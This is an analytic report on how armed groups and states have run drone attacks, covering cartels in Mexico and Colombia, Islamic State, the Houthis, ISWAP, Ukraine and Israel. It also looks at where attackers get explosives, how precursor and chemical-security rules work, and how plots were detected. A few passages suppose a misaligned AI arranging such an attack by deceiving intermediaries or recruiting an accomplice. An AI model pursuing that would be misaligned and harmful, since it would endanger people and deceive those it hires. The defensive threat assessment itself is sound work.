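Anyone in Mexico can buy a drone at a department store. Owners have had to register their drones with the civil aviation agency since 2019, but as in the UAE, a register works better if sellers also record serial numbers. In Colombia, the number of registered drones rose from 55 in 2022 to 7,291 in 2025 as farmers, film crews and surveyors began using them, so a group that buys a few at a time can blend in with many legitimate buyers.

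Investigators have had few seized drones to trace. The Mexican army seized 25 between 2019 and June 2023, and federal prosecutors seized 17 between 2018 and February 2023. That is at most 42 drones, compared with 605 recorded attacks. Tracing every one would at least make full use of the small sample.

Flying and maintaining the drones took more organisation. Police raids uncovered CJNG workshops for modifying drones, and the cartel has dedicated operators. It also trained La Familia Michoacana, then an ally, according to InSight Crime research cited by El Economista. Reports that the CJNG brought in outsiders with paramilitary backgrounds concern combat training and advanced weapons in general. In Colombia, groups recruited or hired technicians and specialist pilots, and dissident factions drew on explosives experts from the old FARC. Unlike some of the suppliers who handled Islamic State's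 orders, these people knew what kind of organisation they were working for. FIP notes that it takes less time to train a drone operator than a fighter.

The claim that cartel members learned to fly drones in Ukraine is less certain. *Intelligence Report Suggests Cartel Members Enlisted in Ukraine to Learn Drone Warfare* (Socalj, 2025) relays an article in the newsletter Intelligence Online about a confidential Mexican memo. The memo warned Ukraine's security service about Mexican volunteers in the International Legion, Ukraine's unit for foreign fighters. *The Future of Criminal Drone Use in Latin America* (Ziemer, 2025) cites Intelligence Online for a stronger version, in which a joint investigation found several people with cartel links and signs of Colombian insurgents. Both accounts rely on the same newsletter, and a warning about suspects falls well short of proving that anyone returned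 and taught others.

Felbab-Brown and the NCITE researchers both describe cartels learning from the way others fight in Ukraine, and some of that knowledge almost certainly spread without cartel members travelling there. Similar equipment, including FPV drones and drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, has since appeared in both Mexico and Colombia, but groups there could have watched videos, hired a veteran or bought what was on the market.

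### The response in both countries

Mexico has relied heavily on punishment. In 2023 the president proposed prison terms of more than 50 years for drone attacks, and a 2024 reform set terms of 15 to 40 years. Legislators also discussed rules on buying and selling drones. Unlike long sentences, which matter only after someone is caught, such rules would give police something to investigate before an attack.

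In July 2025, Colombia's ministries proposed a bill to require drone registration, user certification and remote identification, and to control imports and sales. The bill was still before the Senate in March 2026, although the government had marked it urgent. In August 2026, the new government submitted a bill on the import, manufacture, sale and use of drones, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *¿Qué pasa en Colombia?* (2026).

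The army set up its first drone battalion in October 2025. UNMAS describes it as having about 250 specialists in jamming, while *State response*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), describes it as having 400 pilots with armed drones. The larger plan was a national anti-drone shield worth about $1.7 billion, and the ministry invited 117 companies to bid on it. In November 2026 the new defence minister said that his predecessors had not structured or financed the shield and had left no signed contract.

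More jammers would help only partly. They can interrupt civilian communications and do not work against drones guided by cable, so exposed posts also need physical protection and other ways to detect an attack. FIP wants the government to equip the smallest and most remote units first. Civilians in many of these areas have no protection and usually know a drone is coming only when they hear it.

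## Why explosives have been harder to get than drones

Quadcopters are sold openly in most countries, but munitions for them are not. In February 2017, while Islamic State was bombing Iraqi troops in Mosul, RANE argued that a drone attack in the West would not be especially hard to organise, and that the challenge would be "finding something sufficiently lightweight and deadly to drop". Stratfor's *When Drones Attack* (2018) also argued that the difficulty of obtaining military ordnance or making a substitute would limit such attacks. RANE later bought Stratfor, and both pieces appeared in the same subscription service, so they are closer to one opinion than to two independent ones.

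RANE's evidence was the difference between what jihadist groups could do at home and abroad. Mosul was full of military ordnance, so drone operators there seldom had to make explosives from scratch. Islamic State's supporters in other countries consistently struggled to build reliable bombs. So did Najibullah Zazi and Faisal Shahzad, who plotted bombings in New York after training in person with al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban respectively. Even the experienced men Islamic State sent to Paris in November 2015 had trouble with their home-made explosives, although the group had apparently solved the problem by the time of the Brussels airport attack four months later. A team with experienced members may therefore overcome a lack of skill with time.

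RANE also expected a drone bomb in the West to kill fewer people than a shooting or a vehicle attack. If so, the rarity of drone bombings there is poor evidence that munitions were hard to get, because attackers may have preferred easier weapons that do more harm.

### Where each campaign got its munitions

| Campaign | Main sources | What made them available |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | Light military ordnance for most drone bombs, bulk chemicals for other weapons | Battlefields full of ordnance, traders across the Turkish border |
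| Houthis | Iranian supplies, former army stocks, their own production | A state sponsor, ports and workshops |
| Mexican cartels | Grenades, commercial powder, explosives stolen from mines, home-made devices | A mining industry, areas with little policing |
| Colombian groups | Home-made devices | Explosives experts from the old FARC |

Islamic State's chemical imports are weak evidence about what a drone campaign needs, because the group could probably have bombed Mosul from the air without them. A quadcopter carries very little, and most of the drone attacks used ordnance that already existed. The tonnes of chemicals probably went mainly into larger bombs and rockets. Conflict Armament Research concluded that the group relied heavily on outside supplies until at least 2016 and was not simply looting what it needed from captured towns. Some of its weapons contained parts and precursors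 that factories in Europe and Asia had made only six months earlier.

The Houthis are a poor test of the argument, because Iran largely solved the problem of getting explosives for them. The Century Foundation researchers found that the Houthis now make their own explosives, but with imported chemicals and in workshops that local police will not raid.

Criminal groups in Mexico are a better test. They have no state sponsor, and they are not fighting over cities littered with abandoned shells.

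### More than 1,600 bombs in one Mexican state

State authorities in Michoacán disabled 1,645 improvised explosive devices in 2025, 122.5 per cent more than in 2024, according to Mexico News Daily's *In 1 year, Michoacán authorities deactivated more than 1,600 improvised explosive devices* (2026). The total excludes what the army and the National Guard seized. The head of the state's bomb unit said that all the criminal factions in Michoacán and across the country now use such devices.

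The size of the increase is uncertain. A rise of 122.5 per cent implies about 740 devices in 2024, but Verza reports that authorities deactivated nearly 3,200 in the state that year. Federal seizures may account for the difference. The Mexico Daily Post's *FBI and CBP hold a working group with Michoacan security chiefs* (2025) credited the bomb unit, which the state set up in 2023, with more than 4,000 devices by May 2025. That total is hard to reconcile with 740 in a full year unless it includes joint operations with federal forces. Seizures also rise when police search harder. Even at the lowest of these figures, police in one state were finding about two bombs a day.

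Most of the totals mix drone munitions with landmines and car bombs, but some individual seizures were specifically of drone munitions. In April 2025, soldiers and police in the municipality of Buenavista seized 168 devices designed to be dropped from drones, according to The Mexico Daily Post's *Army seizes 168 drone explosives in Buenavista, Michoacán* (2025). That October, the authorities arrested a suspected member of the Gulf Cartel near the Texas border with 151 drone munitions and 18 drones, according to Counter-IED Report's *Mexico*. A drone that drops its bomb can fly again, so any group would want several munitions for each aircraft, but about eight per drone still does not look like a shortage.

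Armed groups in Michoacán can therefore get munitions for their drones, but poor quality may still limit how well those munitions work. The Mexican army found that the cartels' devices frequently failed to go off, and only about one in eight recorded drone incidents killed anybody. Handling explosives is also dangerous for the attackers. When a car bomb exploded outside a community police station in Coahuayana, Michoacán, in December 2025, the driver and an accomplice reportedly died in the blast. Small Wars Journal said this might mean the bomb went off too early.

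A cartel can survive duds and accidents because it has recruits, money and places where the police seldom come. A small cell in a well-policed city is much more vulnerable because a single accidental explosion would draw investigators. Munitions are a strong constraint where loose ordnance is scarce and police follow up what they find, and a weak one elsewhere.

### Why explosives are easier to notice

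A buyer can fly a quadcopter on the day it arrives and give a reason for having it that nobody will question. With explosives, other people have many more chances to notice something odd, starting with the purchase. Countries commonly require a licence to buy or store commercial explosives, so a lawful sale records the buyer's name and a theft can show up in stock records. Precursors are easier to buy, but a large order needs to come from a business that would plausibly use them, which the phone shop in Şanlıurfa was not.

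As Conflict Armament Research points out, buying on Islamic State's scale also took registered companies, deliveries and bank or online payments. All of these leave records with someone outside the group. A buyer arming only a few drones would need far less material, so an unusually large order would be a less useful warning sign. Rules that restrict a product by its strength, whatever the size of the order, are a better safeguard against small purchases.

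After buying the material, the maker has to store it and work on it. Some chemicals smell strongly enough for neighbours or a landlord to complain, trained dogs can find explosives, and a fire brings the emergency services. The maker also needs skill, which usually takes practice, and a test explosion is hard to hide outside a safe haven. Anyone without the skill has to ask for help or look for a supplier, who may be an undercover officer.

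Getting explosives would be harder for a misaligned AI than for a group whose members already share an aim. An intermediary can buy a quadcopter and post it to a stranger without suspecting anything. Someone who makes or handles a munition is much harder to deceive about its purpose, so the AI would probably need at least one accomplice who knew that the job was illegal and could report it.

### The European Union's rules on precursors

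The EU has restricted sales of explosives precursors since its first regulation on them took effect in September 2014. Governments had to ban or regulate public access to the chemicals on one list, while sellers only had to report suspicious transactions in those on a second. An evaluation annexed to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2018) found the rules "only partially effective". Fewer precursors were on the market and the authorities were detecting more potential threats, but many sellers did not know their duties, enforcement was uneven, and differences between national systems left gaps.

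*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced earlier EU rules on explosives precursors. Members of the public cannot buy restricted precursors above set concentrations unless their country offers licences and grants them one. Professional users can buy stronger products for their work. A front company might claim to be a professional user, so the European Commission has issued guidance on how sellers should verify customers.

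The regulation also requires shops, distributors and online marketplaces to report a suspicious transaction, or an attempted one, within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious, according to a summary by the European Parliament. They may also refuse the sale. Each country must run a contact point that takes reports at any hour, and companies must report significant losses and thefts within 24 hours of discovering them. If a similar duty had applied to the Istanbul distributor of aluminium paste, and its staff had recognised the phone shop's order as odd at the time, the police could have heard about it within a day. The duty does not help if staff fail to recognise a suspicious order, so training matters as much as the deadline.

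The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) covers 28 countries, the EU members and Norway. Seventeen have a ban and eight issue licences, in some cases for only a few substances. The entries for the other three do not specify the system. A ban is simpler to enforce, because shop assistants do not have to judge whether a licence is genuine, but it also shuts out hobbyists with a legitimate use.

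It is difficult to tell how much the 2019 regulation has achieved. The Commission's latest example of an attack with home-made explosives is the Lyon bombing of May 2019, a month before the EU adopted the regulation. This is encouraging, but the Commission did not list every attack, and fewer bombings could also result from better intelligence or from terrorists switching to knives and vehicles. In July 2024 the Commission announced that it would revise the rules and might extend them to other high-risk chemicals, according to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*. The Commission was still evaluating the regulation in November 2025.

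Attacks in the Netherlands are a reason for caution about how far precursor rules limit access to explosives. Dutch police recorded 1,525 attacks with explosives on homes and businesses in 2025, only 18 fewer than the year before, according to DutchNews.nl's *Little change in total explosive attacks on property last year* (2026). The attackers often used heavy fireworks intended for professionals, which precursor rules do little to control. After the Netherlands, France and Sweden asked it to act, the European Commission promised new legislation that could apply from 2030, according to Jacobs's *EU to introduce stricter rules for fireworks after appeal by the Netherlands*. A Dutch member of the European Parliament expects the legislation to include a "fireworks passport" that professionals would have to show, and the EU is considering a system to track where fireworks come from and where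 they are sold.

The Dutch figures show that explosives can circulate widely among criminals in a rich, well-policed country, and that controls on one source need to cover the likely substitutes. The figures are for attacks on property, not drone attacks, so they don't show that the attackers could have made a reliable drone munition.

### The lapse in US chemical security

In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up a programme to protect large stocks of dangerous chemicals, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. When Congress let its legal authority expire in July 2023, the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites out of roughly 45,000 that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals. The high-risk sites had to meet 18 security standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. Congress has not renewed the programme, largely because one senator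 objected, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme, had never assessed the effects of the lapse. The auditors wanted to examine CISA's old inspection data, but the agency no longer kept them in a usable form. Four months into the lapse, CISA estimated that 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*. The estimate shows how quickly the government's information about the industry goes out of date, but it is not evidence that any chemicals were stolen.

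Company representatives and CISA officials told GAO that the most serious loss was the ability to check staff and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot consult themselves. CISA had checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list. The checks cost roughly $500,000 a year for eight years, or about $300,000 per match. Their value depends on what the 13 intended, since being on a watchlist does not prove that someone was planning an attack, and on how many others the checks discouraged from applying.

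Voluntary help has shrunk as well. The number of CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in the year to September 2025, and the agency has cut most of its on-site assessments. GAO recommended that CISA develop a voluntary way for companies to have their staff checked, and seek new legal powers if it needs them. DHS rejected the recommendation, noting that it no longer has the legal framework for the old checks. GAO accepted that a voluntary scheme would raise legal and practical difficulties but kept its recommendation.

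The lapse matters more for theft than for small purchases. The programme selected sites mainly by the amount and concentration of chemicals they held, and was never designed to check customers buying small quantities in shops. Separate federal licensing rules for explosives themselves are still in force. Restoring the programme would make it harder for an insider to steal from a large stock, but stopping a small buyer would require limits on retail sales and a duty to report suspicious orders, as in the EU.

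## How far the campaigns depended on holding territory

Islamic State found most of its drone munitions on battlefields where it held ground, and the Houthis make explosives in workshops that no local police force will raid. Both examples suggest that a drone campaign needs territory, but the two fullest accounts of Islamic State's supplies appear to disagree on this point. Rassler calls the group's control of land and cities "certainly a critical enabling factor" in the growth of its drone programme. Conflict Armament Research concluded in 2020 that the supply chains it had traced "were not reliant on territorial control".

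### Buying without territory, building with it

The two claims mostly concern different activities. Rassler explains how Islamic State came to bomb its enemies dozens of times a month. He argues that conquest gave it space, factories, machinery, explosives and weapons more cheaply than it could have bought them, and he treats its purchases of commercial drones as a separate advantage. Conflict Armament Research explains how people in Britain and Turkey ordered goods, which they could do without living under Islamic State's rule. It meant its conclusion as a warning, because the group's surviving cells in Iraq and Syria were becoming more active in 2020 and might start buying again.

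The same study describes weapons production as coordinated across the land that Islamic State held, so it does not contradict Rassler about manufacturing. Its claim about buying needs qualifying, because the purchases it traced were made in years when the group held territory where goods could be delivered. The officials who worked with smugglers at the Akçakale crossing were based in Tal Abyad, just across the border in Syria. Controlling one side of the crossing did not guarantee delivery. In their report, which investigators could not fully verify, the officials complained that Turkish authorities had closed the gate and held up 125 tonnes of fertiliser. A group without territory would have had nowhere to store that much fertiliser, but it could have received a quadcopter at almost any address.

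### What territory supplied

Territory gave the armed groups workshops, space for tests, storage, recruits, tax income and time to recover from failures. Workshops and test space mattered most for homemade weapons. Islamic State's technicians could work on a two-metre jet engine in Mosul without worrying that a neighbour would call the police. Quadcopters needed less of both because the manufacturer had already tested them, but pilots still needed somewhere to practise.

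A group can store weapons outside its territory more easily than it can make them there. Several sources told Century Foundation researchers that the Houthis' suppliers kept smuggled small arms in safe houses in major Yemeni cities between 2012 and 2015, a period that began before the Houthis took the capital. A group can therefore hide finished weapons in a city it does not rule, although a factory would be much harder to hide.

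Territory also gave foreign supporters somewhere to go, and Islamic State's drone programme drew on members from several continents. Of the benefits of holding territory, tax income probably mattered least to the group's quadcopter bombing, because it spent no more on drone equipment than a small business could have afforded. The Houthis needed far more money because they import engines and machine tools by the container.

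Time may have been the most valuable of these advantages. Islamic State began serious bombing about two years after its first surveillance flights, and the Houthis' drone production became visible about four years after they seized Sana'a. Members of both groups could fail, lose equipment and try again without being arrested.

But holding territory protects a group much better from police than from an air force, which can target workshops and depots in known territory. An air strike in December 2015 killed Sujan in Raqqa, where he had directed purchases in apparent safety, and in 2017 US aircraft destroyed Islamic State's drone depots and pilot schools.

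### After Islamic State lost its ground

Islamic State's drone bombing peaked while Iraqi forces were retaking Mosul, so a group can evidently keep up a campaign from a shrinking enclave as long as its stocks last. The decline later in 2017 is a poor test of whether the group needed territory, because it was also under several other pressures.

The following years are somewhat better evidence. Islamic State still had cells in both countries, quadcopters were still on sale, and some of its members knew how to arm them, but the group is not publicly known to have resumed drone bombing there at anything near its earlier rate. This fits Rassler's view, although the surviving members may have preferred ambushes and roadside bombs.

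Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), a branch of the organisation with its own rural base, later used armed drones. It fights the Nigerian army in the country's north-east and around Lake Chad. On 24 December 2024 it attacked an army base at Wajiroko with four armed drones, injuring at least five soldiers. This was the first known use of drones in direct combat by a terrorist group in the region, according to Adebayo (2025), in *Lake Chad Basin Islamist insurgents raise the stakes with weaponised drones*. Former fighters said trainers sent by Islamic State had helped ISWAP improve its military skills.

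Associated Press' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026) reports that by late 2026 ISWAP had moved from looting drones to making them "on a commercial scale" in its own workshops. ISWAP did this without a state sponsor, so it is a closer parallel to Islamic State in Mosul than to the Houthis. But the evidence comes from one research organisation, the Institute for Security Studies, where Adebayo works. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that the institute interviewed recent defectors and security insiders, who may know only part of the programme.

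The scale of production is also doubtful. A monitoring group estimated that ISWAP obtained about 35 drones in 2025, according to Sky News Arabia's *"المسيّرات" تغير نمط الهجمات الإرهابية بدول الساحل الإفريقي*. That is a small fleet, though production may have grown since. It is unclear whether the workshops build whole aircraft or mainly fit explosives to commercial ones.

Olayinka Ajala, a researcher in Leeds, told Sky News Arabia that higher revenue and better technical skills had allowed groups in the region to move from surveillance to armed attacks. His explanation fits the argument about territory, since a rural base gives a group somewhere to raise money and train people. But ISWAP had been fighting for years before it armed its first drone, so land alone did not give it the skills.

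### Full control in Yemen, partial control in Latin America

North-western Yemen is the clearest case of weapons production growing in territory that a group controls. After the Houthis took Sana'a, Iranian aircraft and ships allegedly delivered large quantities of weapons to its airport and to Red Sea ports, until the Saudi-led coalition intervened. Researchers at the Century Foundation say the Houthis now make or assemble at least four kinds of weapons: mines and other explosive devices, missiles, aerial and seaborne drones, and some small arms. Between 2023 and 2025, two alleged front companies in Djibouti imported an estimated 7,500 to 8,500 tons of ammonium nitrate and other chemicals and sent them on to Houthi areas. A group without ports and warehouses could not have handled that volume.

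Weapons production also helps the Houthis keep their territory. Mines allow a few fighters to defend large areas, and one demining organisation has removed about 460,000 mines, improvised bombs and unexploded munitions across Yemen since 2015. But we can't tell from Yemen how much the Houthis would have achieved with territory alone, because Iran supplied designs, parts and training throughout.

Groups in Mexico and Colombia have run drone campaigns while holding much less territory. The CJNG holds no port or capital city, and Mexican police have raided its drone workshops. It has kept bombing anyway, probably because it can open another workshop in a district that the police seldom visit. In Colombia, few of the attacks in early 2026 were in towns or cities. This partly reflects where the army posts are, but it also fits groups that operate most freely in the countryside.

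Partial control of territory has therefore been enough for short-range bombing with commercial drones, but the Houthis' long-range campaign has depended on both extensive territory and a state sponsor.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases

Two operations in June 2025 appear to show that an attacker does not need to hold territory. On 1 June Ukraine's security service (SBU) carried out Operation Spiderweb, launching 117 FPV drones from lorries near Russian air bases, one of them in eastern Siberia. Preparations took just over a year and a half, according to a Washington Post article republished by Stars and Stripes (2025). Ukraine said the drones hit 41 aircraft and destroyed 12 of them. Satellite images showed damage to at least 12 aircraft, although cloud and the removal of wreckage may have hidden more.

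The SBU first considered a simpler plan that relied on a network of agents, but decided it would do too little damage. Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how a Ukrainian couple living in Chelyabinsk then set up front companies, rented warehouses and hired lorry drivers who did not know what they were carrying. Some of the premises were almost next door to the local headquarters of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, according to Euromaidan Press (2025).

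It is unclear how much of a workshop the couple needed, because Forces News reports that they assembled 150 drones, while Stars and Stripes describes drones crossing the border already packed for the attack. Vasyl Maliuk, the head of the SBU, said his officers had to bribe Russian customs officials because Russia had banned some of the equipment. Separate checks on a sample of lorries after they leave the border would make a single bribe less useful.

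The drivers nearly ruined the operation, even though the SBU had secretly checked them for links to Russian security services. One found the drones and phoned his employer, but he accepted an innocent explanation that Maliuk helped invent. Another reported an electrical fault and then stopped answering his phone. The SBU later learned that a fire and explosion had killed him and destroyed his load. The operation also lost about a month because drivers went on a drinking binge at Easter and nobody could reach them, Maliuk said in remarks reported by RBC-Ukraine.

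Russian police could have uncovered the plan after either the discovery or the explosion. Haulage firms can give drivers someone other than the customer to call about a suspicious load, and police can respond to an unexplained explosion by examining what the lorry was carrying. The case is evidence that people can unknowingly move weapons a long way, but also that they can discover the weapons by accident.

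### Israel's drones inside Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian air defences and missile launchers with drones and other weapons that it had already placed inside the country. More than 200 Israeli fighter aircraft followed within minutes, according to CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*. According to ProPublica, which spoke to ten current and former Israeli intelligence officials, the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had planned the ground operation for more than a year and used about 70 commandos in the first wave. The commandos came from Iran and neighbouring countries and had trained for about five months. Another group attacked the next day.

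The Mossad spent several years identifying missile sites and places to position its teams, and brought in parts for hundreds of drones in the months before the attack, according to Ynetnews' *In suitcases and trucks*, which also relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Israeli planners told ProPublica that lorry drivers had unwittingly carried tons of weapon parts into Iran. Former Mossad officers said agents can keep such equipment in safe houses for years.

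Israel also worked from sites inside Iran. Israeli officials described a secret drone base near Tehran, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Israel launched strikes on Iran from secret base within nation's borders*. Iranian media reported several sites where Israel had assembled attack drones, according to Iran International. Israel had to keep these sites secret but did not have to control the territory around them, and Iranian investigators did not find them in time.

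Most of the details come from the side that carried out the attack. Israeli officials said the commandos destroyed every air-defence battery assigned to them, while Iranian media said the commandos missed their targets and fled without their equipment. Iran's first response, about 200 missiles in four barrages, was weaker than Israel had expected, which fits the Israeli account. But Israel's air force was bombing Iran at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the drones contributed.

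### What the two states had instead

| What territory gives a group | Ukraine's substitute in Russia | Israel's substitute in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops and storage | Rented warehouses | Safe houses and hidden assembly sites |
| Training space | Months of practice for pilots before the attack | Training in Israel and third countries |
| Recruits | A vetted couple, hired drivers | Agents with their own grievances or needs, unwitting drivers |
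| Income | A state budget | A state budget |
| Time to recover from failures | Eighteen months, with room for delays | Several years of preparation |

Both states also had their own territory, where they could develop weapons, train people and plan the attacks out of reach of the enemy's police. They needed to hide only the part of the operation inside enemy territory. The couple from Chelyabinsk had a government's support and left for Kazakhstan four days before the attack. Neither case is evidence that an attacker could secretly run a whole programme in hostile territory.

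The states could also use people they trusted. The SBU gave the couple lie-detector tests. The Mossad put its recruits through psychological assessments and repeated lie-detector tests, and assigned them handlers who became close to them. An Iranian militia had tortured one commando, who agreed to help after the Mossad offered medical treatment for a relative.

Most participants in the Ukrainian operation knew only their own part of it. Maliuk said the drones' makers did not know what the SBU wanted the drones for. But making armed drones was ordinary, legal work in wartime Ukraine, so the makers had little reason to be suspicious. A covert buyer elsewhere would not have a workforce like this. A misaligned AI might be able to hire a driver as the front companies did, but it would lack the state's munitions and the trusted people who prepared the load.

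### One attack or a campaign

A single attack does not require a safe haven. The Ukrainian and Israeli operations are good evidence that a state can manage without one if it can hide a forward base. The 2025 attack on prosecutors in Tijuana suggests that a criminal group can also strike in a city it does not control, although where the attackers prepared is not publicly known. An attacker without a haven or a state's resources would probably have to keep the attack small, because a workshop, a stock of munitions and a team of pilots are hard to hide for long.

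A campaign is harder because the attackers must keep working after the first strike alerts the authorities. Police can look for the sellers, landlords and drivers, and the public knows what to watch for. After the Israeli attack, Iran's intelligence services warned people about drones launched from pickup trucks and other vehicles. Israel had also used drones in Iran in 2022 and 2023, so a state can repeat such attacks without holding territory. But those operations were months or years apart, unlike the regular bombing in Mosul or Michoacán.

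Islamic State, the Houthis, the Mexican and Colombian groups and ISWAP all had a place where they could replace lost equipment and train new people. No non-state group is publicly known to have kept up armed drone attacks for months without one. Five cases do not prove that no group could, particularly since researchers learn more about groups that succeed. A sustained non-state campaign probably does need a safe haven in practice, but a few rural districts that the police seldom enter can be enough. Regular policing of those districts, by officers who stay long enough to know the area, would therefore make a campaign harder to sustain even where drones are easy to buy.

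## Drone plots stopped outside war zones, 2011 to 2026

A plotter in a well-policed country has no safe haven, so a tip from a worried relative or a careless message can end the plot at any stage. Seven cases between 2011 and 2026 suggest how the authorities found people who were planning drone attacks or buying drones for a foreign armed group. The evidence varies in strength. Courts convicted Rezwan Ferdaus in the United States and Mohamad Al Bared in Britain. The Belgian and Kuwaiti accounts come from the authorities, and the men accused of plotting against the White House have pleaded not guilty.

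| Case | What the suspects had | What was missing | Distance from an attack | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferdaus, US, 2011 | One large model aircraft, a storage unit | Explosives of his own, further aircraft | Still preparing when agents delivered explosives | Informant, then undercover agents |
| Danish purchasing case, 2017 | Allegedly drones and infrared cameras | Munitions, which Islamic State had in Syria and Iraq | Supply for a war abroad, not an attack in Denmark | Police investigation, first lead unclear |
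| Al Bared, UK, 2023 | A home-built fixed-wing drone | A payload, a way to deliver the drone to Islamic State | No known date or target | Police investigation, first lead unclear |
| Skyler Philippi, US, 2024 | A drone and a dummy bomb from the FBI | A real explosive | At the launch site, but with a bomb that could not explode | Informants, then undercover agents |
| Belgian arrests, 2025 | An unfinished home-made bomb, a 3D printer | A finished drone, a working bomb | Early preparation | Police investigation, first lead unclear |
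| White House plot, US, June 2026 | Guns, 3D printers, one drone by a suspect's own account | Any confirmed explosive, most of the planned drones | Days from a possible shooting, much further from a drone attack | A suspect's mother, then his phone |
| Kuwait, August 2026 | A drone, according to the interior ministry | No explosive reported | Unclear | Surveillance by the security services |

### Two plots in which the FBI supplied the explosives

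Ferdaus, a physics graduate from Massachusetts, wanted to fly large model aircraft filled with explosives into the Pentagon and the US Capitol. An informant recorded conversations with him from early 2011, and undercover FBI agents posing as al-Qaeda members then took over from the informant. That summer he rented a storage unit under a false name and ordered one aircraft, partly with cash from the agents. In September the agents brought him explosives and guns and arrested him after he locked them away. He pleaded guilty in 2012 and received a 17-year sentence.

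According to prosecutors, the agents told Ferdaus more than once that he could withdraw, and the explosives never endangered the public because the FBI controlled them. He had chosen and photographed the targets, so his intent is well documented, but his ability to carry out the attack is much more doubtful. Experts told reporters at the time that aircraft of that size could not carry enough explosive to seriously damage either building.

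The complaint against Philippi, a Tennessee man whom prosecutors linked to white supremacist ideas, describes a similar operation. He discussed attacks with informants in the summer of 2024, and undercover agents later joined the plan to bomb an electricity substation in Nashville. In November the FBI arrested him near the substation. The drone was switched on, and beside it was a dummy bomb that the agents had supplied.

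Philippi came physically closer to a drone attack than anyone else in the table, but this is weak evidence of what he could have done alone, because the FBI had saved him from having to find explosives. Agents can also give a plotter money, a deadline and the company of people who seem competent. With that help, someone who might otherwise have talked about an attack for years can appear to be about to carry it out.

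Undercover operations can also make a plotter look less capable than he was. Once he thinks he has found a supplier, he stops looking for another, so nobody learns whether he would have found a real one. Keeping him away from real suppliers is also the best practical argument for such operations.

American courts ask whether a defendant was willing to commit the crime before the government encouraged him, not whether he could have managed it without help. A conviction is therefore good evidence of intent but weak evidence of capability. These cases would be more useful for assessing the threat if investigators published what the plotter had bought, built and learned before an informant or agent first spoke to him.

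### Denmark, Britain and Belgium

In September 2017, Danish police arrested a man on suspicion of supplying Islamic State with drones and infrared cameras. He would not have needed to send explosives, because the group already had munitions. A customs officer who opened a parcel of drones and cameras would have found nothing that was illegal in itself.

British prosecutors said Al Bared also intended to supply Islamic State abroad, with a drone meant to carry an explosive or chemical weapon. He was a doctoral student in Birmingham and built the drone with a 3D printer at his home in Coventry. Police arrested him in January 2023 and found conversations about the design and a completed Islamic State application form. He denied supporting the group, but a jury convicted him that September of preparing terrorist acts, and the judge sentenced him to life with a minimum of 20 years.

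His case is evidence that one person with engineering training can build an airframe at home without a workshop or a team, but not that he could have armed it. Visitors might not have recognised the airframe as part of a weapon, because it can pass for a hobby or student project.

In October 2025 Belgian police arrested three young adults in Antwerp over a suspected jihadist plot against politicians, reportedly including Prime Minister Bart De Wever. Prosecutors said a search had found a home-made bomb that did not yet work, a bag of steel balls and a 3D printer, and that the suspects apparently planned to build a drone to carry a bomb. One of the three was soon released. Unlike Al Bared, who had an aircraft but no payload, the suspects had started on the bomb before they had a drone.

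It is unclear what first drew police attention in any of these three cases. Police often have good reason not to disclose a lead from an informant or a foreign intelligence service. The lead could also have come from a seller, so these cases are not evidence for or against purchase checks.

### The alleged plot against the White House fight

Prosecutors allege that eight men from six states planned to attack UFC Freedom 250, a cage-fighting show held on the White House South Lawn on 14 June 2026 in front of roughly 4,300 spectators. The men allegedly planned to set off explosives from drones on one side of the arena and then shoot people as they fled. Their alleged targets included the president, the vice-president and Israel's prime minister.

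The case began when the mother of Tycen Proper, a 19-year-old in Ohio, overheard him on the phone and asked about his plans. He had left his job and spent about $3,000 of his graduation money on weapons and gear, according to NDTV's *Gonna Be A F\*\*\*ing Bloodbath*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation. His mother's tip reached federal investigators on 10 June, four days before the event. An FBI affidavit credits her, according to CBS News, while the Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri* credits both parents. Both can be true, because The New York Times' *Five charged in alleged plot to attack White House with explosive-laden drones* reported that the mother gave the first warning and that the parents called the local police.

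Police took Proper to a hospital, where investigators interviewed him on 11 June. He described the plan and said he had never met the others in person and did not know their names. Messages on his phone led the FBI to several of them. The men had used false names and encrypted apps to stay anonymous, but one unlocked conversation at home undid much of that protection.

Unnamed officials said that at least 23 people had taken part in chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to early reports such as sUAS News' *FBI thwarts multi-drone terror plot targeting Trump's White House UFC event* (2026). An FBI affidavit describes one large chat with about 19 people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both figures may be right, since the group also had smaller chats for particular places and roles. Neither figure is a count of attackers, and some people told investigators they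 had intended only to watch, although suspects have an obvious reason to say so.

#### Whether the group had drones or explosives

The public evidence that the group had a drone is a message from one suspect. The Justice Department alleges in *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot* that Abraham Alvarez, whom the FBI considers the planner, wrote that he had one drone and was working on more. He also claimed to be making explosives, The New York Times reported, but the court papers do not indicate whether investigators found any at his home.

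The Justice Department's published lists of what agents seized from four other defendants include guns, body armour and 3D-printing equipment, but no drones or explosives. On 7 June, a week before the event, another defendant, Michael Thomas, allegedly told the group that "$1300 gets us the drones and the charges", so the group was still collecting money for both.

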